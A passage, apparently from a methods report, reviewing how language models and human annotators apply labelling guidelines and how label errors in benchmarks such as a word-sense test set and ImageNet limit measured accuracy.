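Adding examples to the guideline raised the score by 0.226 on the Pakistani reports, and the neighbours' vote alone recovered 93% of that gain. On the manifestos, the vote recovered 75% of the gain from adding examples. Once Mistral-7B had the examples, the guideline added nothing on any of the three datasets. The language model helped when the neighbours disagreed. On the quarter of manifesto sentences in the development data where support for the top two labels was closest, the model was right 48% of the time, compared with 29% for the vote.

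A model can go wrong by copying the label of a similar example, as it did with one manifesto sentence from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. The sentence reads "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." Its gold label is "market regulation", but Mistral-7B answered "economic growth", the label of the most similar example, which was about wanting a successful economy for Wales. The prompt also contained the definition of market regulation and another example with that label.

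Mishra and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the example labels by swapping two labels in the examples, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", and leaving the texts unchanged. The table shows how often Llama-3.3-70B then switched from one of the two labels to the other.

| Information in the prompt | US protests | Violence in Pakistan | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with swapped labels | 69% | 89% | 71% |
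| The same examples and the original guideline | 20% | 79% | 9% |

The guideline largely kept the larger model from switching its answers on two datasets but barely did so on the third. It helped the smaller Mistral-7B less, and between 26% and 65% of that model's answers still switched. Adding the guideline also added a list of valid categories, so the definitions may not account for all of the improvement.

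The examples could also help a model follow a new guideline. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B scored about 0.02 against the new scheme. When they relabelled the examples to match the new definitions, its score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. The model could evidently produce the new labels but needed examples of them. Other small models did worse in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025). Given examples of film reviews with the positive and negative labels reversed, they matched the reversed labels only about 52% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Copying labels may be easier when the examples closely resemble the text being classified, as they did in Mishra and colleagues' experiment.

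A team that revises its guideline should also relabel its examples. If the Crowd Counting Consortium gave a model its current rules alongside examples from 2022, the model would still learn from the examples that a picket line counts.

### Newer models and realistic definitions

Most of these models were small or date from 2024 or earlier, and annotators have no practical need to label riots as assassinations. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a more natural task in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They gave Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. Each model labelled the same texts under every definition and, as a control, under paraphrases of a single definition.

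For protest, switching between definitions changed 40% to 47% of the labels on average, depending on the model, while paraphrasing changed 6% to 12%. Switching definitions had the larger effect for every concept and every model, though for hate speech it changed only 3% to 5% of the labels, compared with 1% to 2% for paraphrasing. Some of the protest texts were borderline cases that the researchers chose because the definitions treat them differently, so the changes would probably be smaller for ordinary news.

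The models' answers also changed in the direction the written rules required. All three models counted a dozen people demonstrating outside a school as a protest under ACLED's minimum of three participants, but not under another project's minimum of 50, and gave the minimum as their reason. When the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2024 rules replaced its 2021 rules, Sonnet changed 309 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 14 the other way. For one of the 309, a report of nurses picketing a hospital, Sonnet cited the exclusion of workers' pickets.

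Mamaev and colleagues had no gold labels, so they could show that the models responded to the definitions but not that the answers were correct. They could still detect some mistakes by comparing two definitions of assassination, which were identical except that the stricter one required the victim to die. Any text that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, but of the texts the models accepted under the stricter definition, they accepted only 90% to 96% under the looser one. Sonnet also changed its answer on about 8% of texts when given the same prompt again.

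The models could also answer "indeterminate" if a text lacked a fact that the definition required, such as the size of the crowd. They did so for 9% to 63% of the protest texts, depending on the model and the definition. A prompt without this option would have hidden these cases, and a benchmark with yes-or-no gold labels has to label each one yes or no.

These results are more encouraging than those with scrambled definitions, but the models and the task both changed, so it isn't clear which made the difference. The newer models may follow instructions better, but it is also easier to narrow the ordinary meaning of "protest" than to replace it with another word's. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) found that some fairly recent models still reverted to standard meanings in a test on logic circuits. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro answered 86% of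 the questions with redefined terms correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 71%. Claude, for example, rejected a non-standard definition of a type of logic gate and used the textbook one. Only a minority of the test's 30 questions redefined a term, so one or two answers account for the gap between the models. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

### What a benchmark score shows about the guideline

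A high score doesn't show that a model followed the guideline. The nearest-neighbour vote scored 0.760 on the Pakistani reports without the guideline, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.704 with the guideline and no examples. The vote's extra points come from information in the labels, as they do for the model that learns an unwritten rule in the 100-article example. The vote might be the better choice for a team that wants more labels of the same kind, but it wouldn't help if the team changed a definition.

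The best way to test whether a model follows the guideline is to use texts where the written rule and the likely shortcut give different answers, such as reports of pickets after a project has stopped counting strikes. A benchmark may contain few of these texts. If 3% of its articles were about pickets, a model could get all of them wrong and still score 97%.

A low score doesn't show that the guideline is unclear. In He and colleagues' study, the language models reached 0.633 with the enriched guideline, but an older system scored 0.824 on the same 15 categories. Researchers had turned the written rules into handwritten statements and a decision tree for that system, so the rules supported far better results than the language models got from them, though the researchers may have added some knowledge of their own. A guideline's layout can also affect the score. When Halterman and Keith reorganised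 the Crowd Counting Consortium's guideline into labelled parts, such as definitions and clarifications, Mistral-7B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.65.

Inconsistent gold labels can also keep a score low. Tai and Li found nearly identical BFRS reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses, some labelled as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on armed groups. Mishra and colleagues found word-for-word duplicates with conflicting labels in all three of their training sets, including forty in the protest data, perhaps because one article can describe several events. A model that gives both copies of a text the same answer must get one wrong, however clear the guideline is.

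## Two benchmarks whose labels became the limit: word senses and photographs

Label errors matter little while models make far more mistakes than the labels contain. As models improve, wrong labels account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes, until even a much better model can hardly raise its score. Two well-known benchmarks, one for word senses and one for photographs, have come close to this point. Researchers rechecked the labels in both and rescored the same models, so it is possible to estimate how much of the limit came from the labels.

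### Choosing the sense of a word

In word sense disambiguation, a system chooses which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. "Field", for example, can mean farmland, a battlefield or a place with oil under it. Most English systems choose from the senses in WordNet, and since 2017 researchers have tested these systems on a collection of five older test sets.

For years the best systems were trained on SemCor, a collection of texts in which people had labelled 226,036 words with their WordNet senses. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade-long plateau, with these supervised systems scoring between 79% and 83%. The systems it cites in that range date from 2020 and 2021, so the plateau was probably shorter. But progress had clearly slowed, and researchers generally trusted the labels and tried to improve the models.

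In 2022, Marco Maru and colleagues published a corrected version of the test labels, covering 4,917 items. Philippov and colleagues then searched this version for remaining errors. Most of them work for Glite, a company building a dictionary for language learners. They ran eight versions of the language model GPT-5.5 on every item and picked out the 363 for which the output of at least six versions disagreed with the label.

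Three professional lexicographers reviewed these items independently. They saw the full context and every WordNet sense of the word, but not the existing label or one another's answers, and they could say that no sense fitted. A rule fixed in advance required at least two lexicographers to support a label. They changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The other 56 items were removed from the benchmark, 27 because at least two lexicographers couldn't answer and 29 because no two agreed on a sense.

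The review had some weaknesses. The software highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had found plausible, to make long lists easier to read, and this may have influenced the lexicographers. One of the three lexicographers also co-wrote the paper, although the rule prevented her from changing a label alone. Nobody reviewed a random sample of the other 4,554 items, so the number of wrong labels in the whole benchmark is unknown.

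### Why newer models gained most from the corrections

Philippov and colleagues scored each system's answers against three successive sets of labels. The answers and the 4,861 items were the same each time, so any difference in score came from the labels.

| System | 2017 labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
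| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC (supervised) | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| ESCHER (supervised) | 77.7% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| BEM (supervised) | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% |
| SANDWiCH (supervised) | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

The three language models gained about ten points in all, roughly a third of them from the lexicographers' corrections. ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM gained between three and four points, almost entirely from the 2022 revision.

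The 211 changed labels explain the difference in the last step. GPT-5.5 had given the new label for 190 of them and the old one for five. ConSeC had given the new label for 113 and the old one for 79, so its losses offset most of its gains. Its remaining mistakes were mainly on items whose labels didn't change.

SANDWiCH had the highest score under the 2017 labels but was ten points behind GPT-5.5 under the newest ones. It may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes along with their correct labels, though Philippov and colleagues don't test this.

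The way they selected items also favoured GPT-5.5. The lexicographers saw only items where GPT-5.5's answer differed from the old label, so they could overturn many of its supposed mistakes but had little chance of finding new ones. If GPT-5.5 and the old label were wrong in the same way, nobody checked the item. Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection and still gained 3.3 points in the last step, so the effect isn't specific to GPT-5.5. But the leading models often agree with one another even when the lexicographers don't, so starting from the items where ConSeC's answer differed from the label might have revealed different errors and narrowed the gap.

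If the 4,554 unreviewed labels are all correct, 4.3% of the 2022 labels were wrong, and a system that always gave the right sense would have scored 95.7% against them. The best model scored 92.1%, so more than half of its apparent errors could have come from the labels.

### Retraining the older systems

The supervised systems barely benefited from corrected test labels but improved when retrained on corrected training labels. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all of SemCor for $866, and its labels differed from the originals for 21% of the words. They then retrained three of the older systems on the new labels, changing nothing else.

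| System | 2017 test labels, before and after | 2022 test labels, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% → 81.1% | 77.2% → 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% → 82.4% | 79.3% → 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% → 84.1% | 82.3% → 87.6% |

The retrained systems probably didn't improve just by learning to imitate GPT-5.5, because people produced both sets of test labels in the table without its help. If the relabelling had mostly added GPT-5.5's quirks, the systems should have matched those labels less often. Relabelling SemCor with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from a different company, gave similar gains. No lexicographer checked the new training labels, though, so the 21% is only the rate at which they disagreed with the original labels, and the original label may have been right in many of those cases.

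The gains came from words used in a less common sense. WordNet generally lists a word's most frequent sense first, and that sense made up 73.7% of the original SemCor labels and 68.1% after relabelling. The retrained systems improved by 12 to 18 points on test items where a later sense was correct, and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points where the first sense was correct. The most likely explanation is that SemCor's annotators chose the first sense too readily, and systems trained on their labels did the same.

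Old training labels were only part of the cause of the plateau. Philippov and colleagues also built a modern system with the same basic design as BEM. Trained on the relabelled data, it scored 83.6% on the 2017 labels, 2.6 points above the retrained BEM. Retraining on the new labels had raised BEM's score by 3.4 points, so the two improvements were similar in size.

### Wrong senses and senses that are too similar

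Some of the corrections fixed plain mistakes. In one sentence, American companies "walked away with stakes in just two of the 10 auctioned fields". The 2022 label for "fields" was the sense meaning cleared land, usually enclosed. All three lexicographers chose the sense meaning land with something valuable underneath, such as oil. Any careful reader can see the error, and changing the label fixes it.

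Other items cannot be repaired this way. One is the word "evidence" in the phrase "there was no evidence the jury was driven by passion", from a report about a court ruling. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense, grounds for a belief. The third chose the legal sense, the material that establishes facts at a trial, because the context was a court ruling. Both readings are reasonable, and hardly any reader would understand the sentence differently depending on which was chosen. The two-of-three rule still makes the everyday sense the gold label, so a model that chooses the legal sense is marked wrong.

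All three lexicographers chose the same answer for only 35.5% of the 363 reviewed items, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.537. The team had picked these items because model predictions disagreed with their labels, so agreement on ordinary items would be higher. When Philippov and colleagues merged similar senses into broader concepts, all three lexicographers agreed on 63.1% of the items, and kappa rose to 0.740.

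Merging categories always makes agreement easier, so the team also tried random groupings of the same sizes. These raised kappa by about 0.09 on average, less than half as much as the real grouping. The real grouping comes from Glite's own dictionary, so the company has an interest in the result. Three public groupings also raised kappa, but only to between 0.575 and 0.683. The finding that grouping related senses raises agreement is therefore well supported, but the size of the increase depends on who decides which senses belong together.

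WordNet can also lack the right sense. One writer suggests that "it would be helpful if our political leaders were mute". The only available sense of "mute" was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness, so all three lexicographers declined to answer. A model that has to choose from the list can't give a correct answer either.

### One label for each photograph

ImageNet's validation set, probably the most widely used benchmark in computer vision, contains 50,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. Its makers searched the web for each class name, then asked people whether each photograph they found contained an object of that class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that these annotators saw only the proposed label and were told to ignore other objects, so they could follow their instructions perfectly and still approve a poor label. Beyer,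 Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, give the example of a school bus labelled "passenger car", which seems acceptable until someone sees that "school bus" is also on the list.

The list itself causes trouble because some classes overlap. It has separate entries for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "elephant" and "tusker", although a tusker may well be an elephant. A model cannot work out from a photograph of a laptop whether the label is "laptop" or "notebook".

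A single label also fits badly when a photograph shows several things. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct classes would match the original label for about 30% of the photographs in the "desktop computer" class. Two leading models matched it for 71%. They had evidently learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use, which improves their scores without making them better at recognising what a photograph shows.

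Finally, many of the classes are animals that only a specialist can reliably tell apart. The list includes both the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees, two breeds of large white dog. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, a snake that non-experts would find almost identical. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

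### Relabelling ImageNet

Beyer and colleagues were among the first to relabel the validation set. They used models to propose several classes for each photograph, and five people judged whether each class was present. The original labels matched the new ones for 90.0% of photographs, while two of the best models of 2020 matched them for 90.5%. By this measure, the models' labels were slightly more accurate than ImageNet's own, but the margin is tiny, and one of the two models was among those used to propose the classes.

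In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined every apparent mistake that one strong model made on 20,000 photographs, to which people had already added extra correct labels. A panel of five reviewed all 676 cases and found that in 298 (44%), the model's answer was correct or unclear, or the label was faulty. The paper's title comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" and which the model classified as "bagel". ImageNet has no rule for when dough becomes a bagel. About 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes were obvious, so the model still had room to improve.

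Volkov and colleagues have since relabelled all 50,000 photographs from scratch, drawing a box around each object that a viewer would notice immediately. Their results distinguish wrong labels from incomplete ones.

| Contents of the photograph | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, and the original label is right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
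| One class, but the original label is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to about 12% of the original labels, but that figure depends on the rules for relabelling. Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, using earlier research on ImageNet's faults. Instead, annotators kept finding new questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team first asked annotators to label every visible object, then limited the task to objects that stand out, because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

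Correcting the labels again helped some models much more than others. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose only from 91.3% to 91.4%. Part of any gain comes from more lenient scoring, which now accepts any of the classes in a photograph. But on the 2,763 photographs with one class and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 named the right class 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. Where the original label was right, EVA-02 was far ahead. EVA-02 had probably learned some of ImageNet's mistakes, as SANDWiCH may have done with word senses.

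### Keeping only the items that models get wrong

Once most models score well on a benchmark, researchers often make a harder one by keeping only the items that models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, calls this a failure screen and shows that it collects label errors. Only some models get a difficult photograph wrong. But if a photograph of a bridge is labelled "pier", a model is marked right only if it mistakes the bridge for a pier, so even a strict screen is likely to keep the photograph.

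Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's validation set, using Volkov and colleagues' labels as the standard and excluding the 2% of photographs with uncertain annotations.

| Photographs kept | Share of the full set | Share of these with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 classifier gets wrong | about 25% | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

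By these figures, about a fifth of the wrongly labelled photographs survived the strictest screen, but less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones did. Across hundreds of screens, the share of wrong labels in the surviving set grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the set halved. The factor was 1.34 when Guo added more classifiers and 1.49 when each classifier had to fail on more crops of the same photograph. Between the last two rows of the table, the set halves about 2.7 times and the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of 2.2, or about 1.33 per halving.

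A benchmark builder would want correctly labelled photographs of a single class that none of the 66 classifiers could identify, but only 11% of the remaining images fit that description. Most of the other correctly labelled images showed several objects, so a model could be marked wrong for naming an object that was in the photograph but wasn't the labelled one.

The exact rate of increase doesn't hold for every collection. In ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, 67% of the photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong had a wrong label, although the curve from the original set predicted 46%. The basic problem also affects published benchmarks such as ImageNet-Hard, which kept photographs that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those that Guo could check, none of the labels the benchmark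 accepts is correct.

ImageNet-A is an exception. It consists of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers misclassified, but it uses only 200 of ImageNet's classes. When Guo applied a similar screen to ImageNet's validation photographs, with answers restricted to those 200 classes, 2.3% remained. A screen that strict was predicted to leave a set with 60.4% wrong labels, but the measured share was 24.1%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% remained and 28% of those had wrong labels, close to the predicted share. Having fewer possible answers made it easier for the classifier to match both right and wrong labels, so the restriction removed many photographs without raising the share of wrong labels much further.

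The published ImageNet-A also went through a human check, in which annotators picked out clear photographs of single objects. One person labelled 200 of its photographs for Guo without seeing any model's answers, and could decide on a label for 140. About 10% of those 140 had a wrong label, similar to the rate in ImageNet as a whole. The true rate could be quite different because the sample was small and the annotator was unsure about the other 60.

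Wrong labels on ImageNet-Hard have little effect on the ranking of models. Guo rescored the photographs from ImageNet, accepting only classes that Volkov and colleagues had found in them and leaving out photographs in which they had found none. Models in the top ten moved by two places at most. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for right answers but lost credit for matching wrong labels. The errors matter more to anyone who uses individual failures as evidence of what models can't see.

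Philippov and colleagues also used a failure screen to select word senses. GPT-5.5 disputed 363 of the 4,917 labels, and the lexicographers changed or removed 267 of those items (74%). Here, though, the researchers checked the selected items before using them, which automated searches for benchmark defects also require.

### Carelessness, definitions and expertise

In the word-sense test, the sense definitions limit scores more than careless labelling does. GPT-5.5 gained 3.8 points when the lexicographers corrected the labels, but only 1.3 points when both its answers and the labels used Glite's broader concepts. About two thirds of the gain came from senses that Glite's own dictionary treats as the same. For example, two WordNet senses of "week" differ only in whether the seven days start on a Sunday. The remaining third includes plain mistakes, such as the one about oil fields.

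The same is true of the errors that remain. GPT-5.5 misses about 214 of the 4,861 items, but only about 63 when similar senses count as one. Some of that drop would occur under any grouping, and some of the 63 may be label errors that nobody has found. Carelessness probably affected the training data more, since annotators there seem to have chosen the first sense too often. A lack of expertise explains little, because professional lexicographers often disagreed about the disputed items too.

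Nobody has sorted ImageNet's wrong labels by cause, so the share due to each cause is less certain. The rule of one label per photograph affects the most images, since a third of them show several classes, but it makes a label incomplete more often than wrong. Many of the wrong labels probably result from a fault in the instructions, which asked people about one class at a time. It's impossible to tell from the label alone whether a suspension bridge was labelled "pier" because of carelessness or because of those instructions.

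Expertise matters much more for the photographs than for the word senses. Beyer and colleagues found that their new labels were clearly better than the originals for most classes, but only about as good for animals and other classes that non-experts struggle to distinguish. Using five ordinary annotators per photograph did not make up for their lack of expertise. Vasudevan and colleagues cite an earlier check by bird experts, which found that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird photographs were labelled with the wrong species. Volkov and colleagues' seven annotators were not specialists either and relied on reference photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people identify wildlife, so some of the new animal labels may also be wrong.

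## How much disagreement a clearer guideline can remove

When Philippov and colleagues merged similar word senses, their lexicographers agreed more often. Many projects can't merge categories because they need the distinctions, so they rewrite the guideline instead. Clearer rules should help if annotators disagree because the old rules were unclear. They won't make careless annotators more attentive, and they can't supply facts missing from the text.

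### Texts that divide people also divide models

In their comparison without calibration, Nakamura and colleagues gave the same guidelines to three human coders (the paper's authors), 13 language models and 165 crowd workers. For each of the 14 political science studies, the coders and the models decided whether each of 100 texts belonged to a category. Each crowd worker labelled 20 texts for one task.

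The coders' alpha ranged from 0.87 to −0.02, which is slightly worse than chance. The table shows six of the 14 tasks.

| Category | Krippendorff's alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning in candidates' messages | 0.87 | 99% |
| Fiscal policy in World Bank loan conditions | 0.73 | 88% |
| Gun regulation in editorials and letters | 0.41 | 72% |
| Commercial issues in interviews with diplomats | 0.37 | 90% |
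| Political content in advice during crises | 0.27 | 64% |
| Emotive rhetoric in parliament | −0.02 | 53% |

Alpha is low for the diplomats' interviews partly because few of them concerned commercial issues. Rarity does not explain the result for emotive rhetoric, since the coders agreed only about half the time, as they would have by labelling at random. One difficulty was that members of parliament routinely thank and praise one another, and the guideline had no rule on whether such courtesies count as emotive.

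The guidelines were also very short. Most of the original studies hadn't published theirs, so Nakamura and colleagues reconstructed them from the articles with help from GPT-5.5, and generally limited the definition and each rule to about ten words. To check whether this brevity caused the disagreement, they labelled texts from three more datasets using detailed guidelines from other researchers. These specialists' guidelines still left plenty of disagreement on two of the datasets, where Nakamura and colleagues' alpha was 0.51 and 0.55 and the original coders' was 0.45 and 0.56.

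The models agreed more with the coders on tasks where the coders agreed more with one another. On the seven tasks with the highest human agreement, the coders' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral-7B, the oldest, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the coders. On the other seven tasks, the coders averaged 0.28 and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44.

Models and coders tended to disagree on the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder's labels and sorted the texts by whether the other two coders agreed. In the tasks with higher agreement, models matched the set-aside labels on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, but on only 66% when they didn't. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided the coders.

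Five political scientists with doctorates each labelled 20 texts on either climate security or fiscal policy. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that were easy for the models and 60% of the time on texts on which the models disagreed, exactly the same rates as the three coders. Crowd workers agreed only 60% of the time even on the easy texts, so much of their disagreement must have had other causes, such as inattention or unfamiliarity with the subject.

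These results don't prove that the contested texts lack a right answer, because a hard text with one right answer would also cause mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues tested six features of a text, including rare words, negation and hedging, and found that only length predicted disagreement, and only among the human coders. They suspect that ambiguity depends on how a text relates to a particular rule. The parliamentary thanks fit this explanation, since they are easy to understand but hard to classify without a rule on courtesies.

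### A guideline before and after rewriting

To test whether clearer rules help, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the guideline for one task and relabelled the same 100 texts. The texts came from *Informing the Leader* (Schub, 2022), which examines the advice American officials gave during Cold War crises. Coders had to decide whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics and resolve or about military matters. One difficult memo discussed both diplomatic steps to calm the Angola-Zaire border and foreign military aid to Angolan rebels.

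After the guideline was rewritten, the coders' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. If the two categories stayed about as common as before, the rewrite roughly halved the rate at which two coders disagreed, from 36% to about 18%. Alpha was still just below 0.667, the minimum for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule of thumb.

Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders under the new guideline, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse. Nakamura and colleagues think that weaker models may struggle to apply longer instructions consistently.

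The rise from 0.27 to 0.64 probably overstates what rewriting a guideline usually achieves. This was the only task labelled both before and after a rewrite, and its initial agreement was the third lowest of the 14, so it had a lot of room to improve. The coders had also seen the texts before, and one of the three had written the new guideline. The models retained nothing from the first round, but their agreement with the coders could have risen just because the coders' labels became more consistent.

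The crowd workers provide a cleaner test, because none of them had labelled the texts before or helped with the rewrite. Nakamura and colleagues randomly gave the old guideline to ten workers and the new one to twelve, and both groups labelled the same 20 texts. Two workers picked at random disagreed on about 46% of texts under the old guideline and 31% under the new one, and alpha rose from 0.05 to 0.36. The new wording itself must therefore have made the workers more consistent. It's less clear that it brought them closer to the reading the coders intended, because their agreement with the three coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance.

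It isn't clear which change helped. The paper describes clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance on mixed cases. But the definitions and rules printed in its appendix are almost identical in the two versions, and the main addition is four example texts, two political and two military. Either the examples produced most of the improvement, or the old guideline as printed differs slightly from the one the coders used.

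A separate experiment tested other parts of the guidelines on seven open models, across all 14 tasks. Adding explicit rules for "yes", "no" and borderline cases raised agreement with the coders by about three percentage points, more than adding any other part did. Adding the short definition raised it by less than one point. The experiment didn't vary the number of examples.

### Readers who didn't help write the guideline

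*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) tests an annotation method called SILICON on seven cases from management research. For four of the cases, covering six labelling tasks, the team developed its own guidelines. Three research assistants labelled a sample separately, discussed their disagreements in recorded meetings and revised the guideline. They repeated this until they reached a preset level of agreement on new texts. The other three cases reused published guidelines and labels.

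GPT-4o then labelled texts for the six tasks, using either the refined guideline or a "one-shot" guideline from earlier research that hadn't gone through these rounds. Its kappa with the assistants' majority label was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with the refined guideline. The largest gains were in two tasks on customer service chats, where the one-shot guidelines had produced a kappa below 0.1.

The comparison favours the refined guideline because the assistants had used it to produce the reference labels. If the one-shot guideline defined a category differently, GPT-4o could have applied that definition perfectly and still been marked wrong. The gain shows that the refined text conveyed the assistants' definitions much better to a model that couldn't ask questions, but not that those definitions were better.

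Cheng and colleagues also gave the finished guidelines to three other research assistants, who hadn't helped write them. They call the original assistants "experts" and the newcomers "crowdsourced" workers, though the experts were undergraduates. The experts agreed with one another more than the newcomers did on all six tasks, by 0.1 to 0.4 in kappa. On the task of labelling what customers wanted from a chat, kappa was 0.61 among the experts and 0.23 among the newcomers.

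This gap resembles the one between trained coders and outsiders on the credit-claiming guideline, but it is better evidence because both groups came from one project and followed the same procedure. The experts had more practice, which explains some of the difference. Much of the rest probably came from conclusions they reached in their meetings but never wrote down. Even after several rounds of rewriting, newcomers could not apply the guideline as consistently as the people who wrote it.

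On the customer intentions task, every model agreed more with the newcomers than with the experts, by 0.16 to 0.23 in kappa. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to mistakes that models and newcomers share because neither has learned the experts' unwritten criteria. Calling these labels mistakes assumes that the experts' understanding is the standard, but the experts may have departed from the published guideline.

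### Should everyone give the same answer?

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that much of the disagreement between annotators is information that researchers should keep rather than remove. In one example, a person is asked whether everything is OK and replies that they are just mad at their agent. An annotator who has to label the reply "yes" or "no" could reasonably choose either. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that only one answer can be right, and reserves "error" for lapses such as a moment's inattention.

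Plank cites Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which treats annotators' different answers as a range of reasonable interpretations. Plank also cites a study of whether one sentence follows from another, which found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. A majority vote would replace that variation with a single label per item.

Plank therefore asks researchers to publish every annotator's label and to stop scoring models only against the majority. Suppose that three of five annotators call a joke offensive. One model gives a 95% probability that it is offensive and another gives 60%. Both match the majority label, so accuracy can't separate them. Cross-entropy can. It takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each annotator's answer and averages the results, so lower is better:

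first model: −(0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05) = 1.23

second model: −(0.6 × ln 0.60 + 0.4 × ln 0.40) = 0.67

The second model scores better because it also predicts how people divide.

Whether each item should have one answer or several depends on what the labels are for. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) summarises two options named by Röttger and colleagues (2022). In prescriptive annotation, the guideline sets out one view of the task, and annotators apply it regardless of their own opinions. In descriptive annotation, annotators answer according to their own views, and the labels record the differences. A third option, which Ruggeri and colleagues call perspectivist, gives everyone the same guideline but accepts more than one answer per item.

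A researcher who wants to know which jokes offend people should use descriptive annotation, since a rule that made everyone give the same answer would hide the differences being studied. A benchmark that tests whether a model enforces a policy needs a prescriptive guideline. If a website bans a category of post, a moderator has to remove each post or leave it up, and can't decide which from a 60–40 split among annotators. A dataset that counts protests also needs a prescriptive guideline, because each event is either counted or not. Cheng and colleagues recommend their method only for prescriptive tasks, and warn that pursuing agreement can hide real differences when those differences are the subject of the research.

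Descriptive annotation still needs a clear question. When asked of a joke, "Is this offensive?" could mean "Does it offend you?" or "Would it offend most people?", and annotators who read it differently will disagree even if they share the same feelings about the joke. Similarly, if half the annotators count strikes as protests because nobody told them not to, their split mostly reflects the guideline rather than anything about strikes. Plank acknowledges that the problem of separating errors from meaningful variation is unsolved. Publishing individual labels is worthwhile in either case, since a prescriptive project can use the splits to find missing rules.

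### Higher agreement on the wrong thing

A prescriptive project can always raise agreement by making its rules more mechanical. At the extreme, annotators could label an article "protest" whenever it contains that word. Suppose 20 of 100 articles report protests, and the word appears in 14 of them and in 10 of the other 80, such as one where a minister "protested" his innocence. The table compares this rule with two annotators who use their judgement, each label 90% of the articles in each category correctly, and make mistakes independently.

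| | Keyword rule | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 100% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1 | 0.53 |
| Labels that match the intended definition | 84% | 90% |

A project that chose its rule by kappa would choose the less accurate labels.

*The Mobilizing Effect of Parties' Moral Rhetoric* (Jung, 2020) used a rule like this, classifying sentences from party manifestos with a dictionary of words associated with concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. A dictionary always gives the same sentence the same label, whereas Nakamura and colleagues' coders had an alpha of only 0.46 when they judged moral rhetoric for themselves. But a dictionary that included "justice" would count a reference to the Ministry of Justice as a moral appeal, which is why Nakamura and colleagues' guideline lists moral words in names and policy labels as a borderline case.

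Nakamura and colleagues describe a trade-off between reliability (different people get the same result) and validity (the result measures the intended concept). Mechanical rules improve reliability but often reduce validity, while rules that leave more to the reader's judgement tend to do the opposite. A default for unclear texts also risks reducing validity.

An example in a guideline can also fix the label for one text without making the underlying rule clear. Nakamura and colleagues revised a second guideline, on whether UN speeches present climate change as a security threat, though they didn't measure agreement before and after the revision. One speech lists climate change, refugees, war and violence as challenges needing urgent action. They call it ambiguous under the original study's definition, because the references to war may have nothing to do with climate. The revised guideline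 uses this speech as an example of "yes", but it also instructs annotators to answer "no" when the security language concerns a separate issue. Annotators who remember the example will agree about that speech, but they could still disagree about similar ones.

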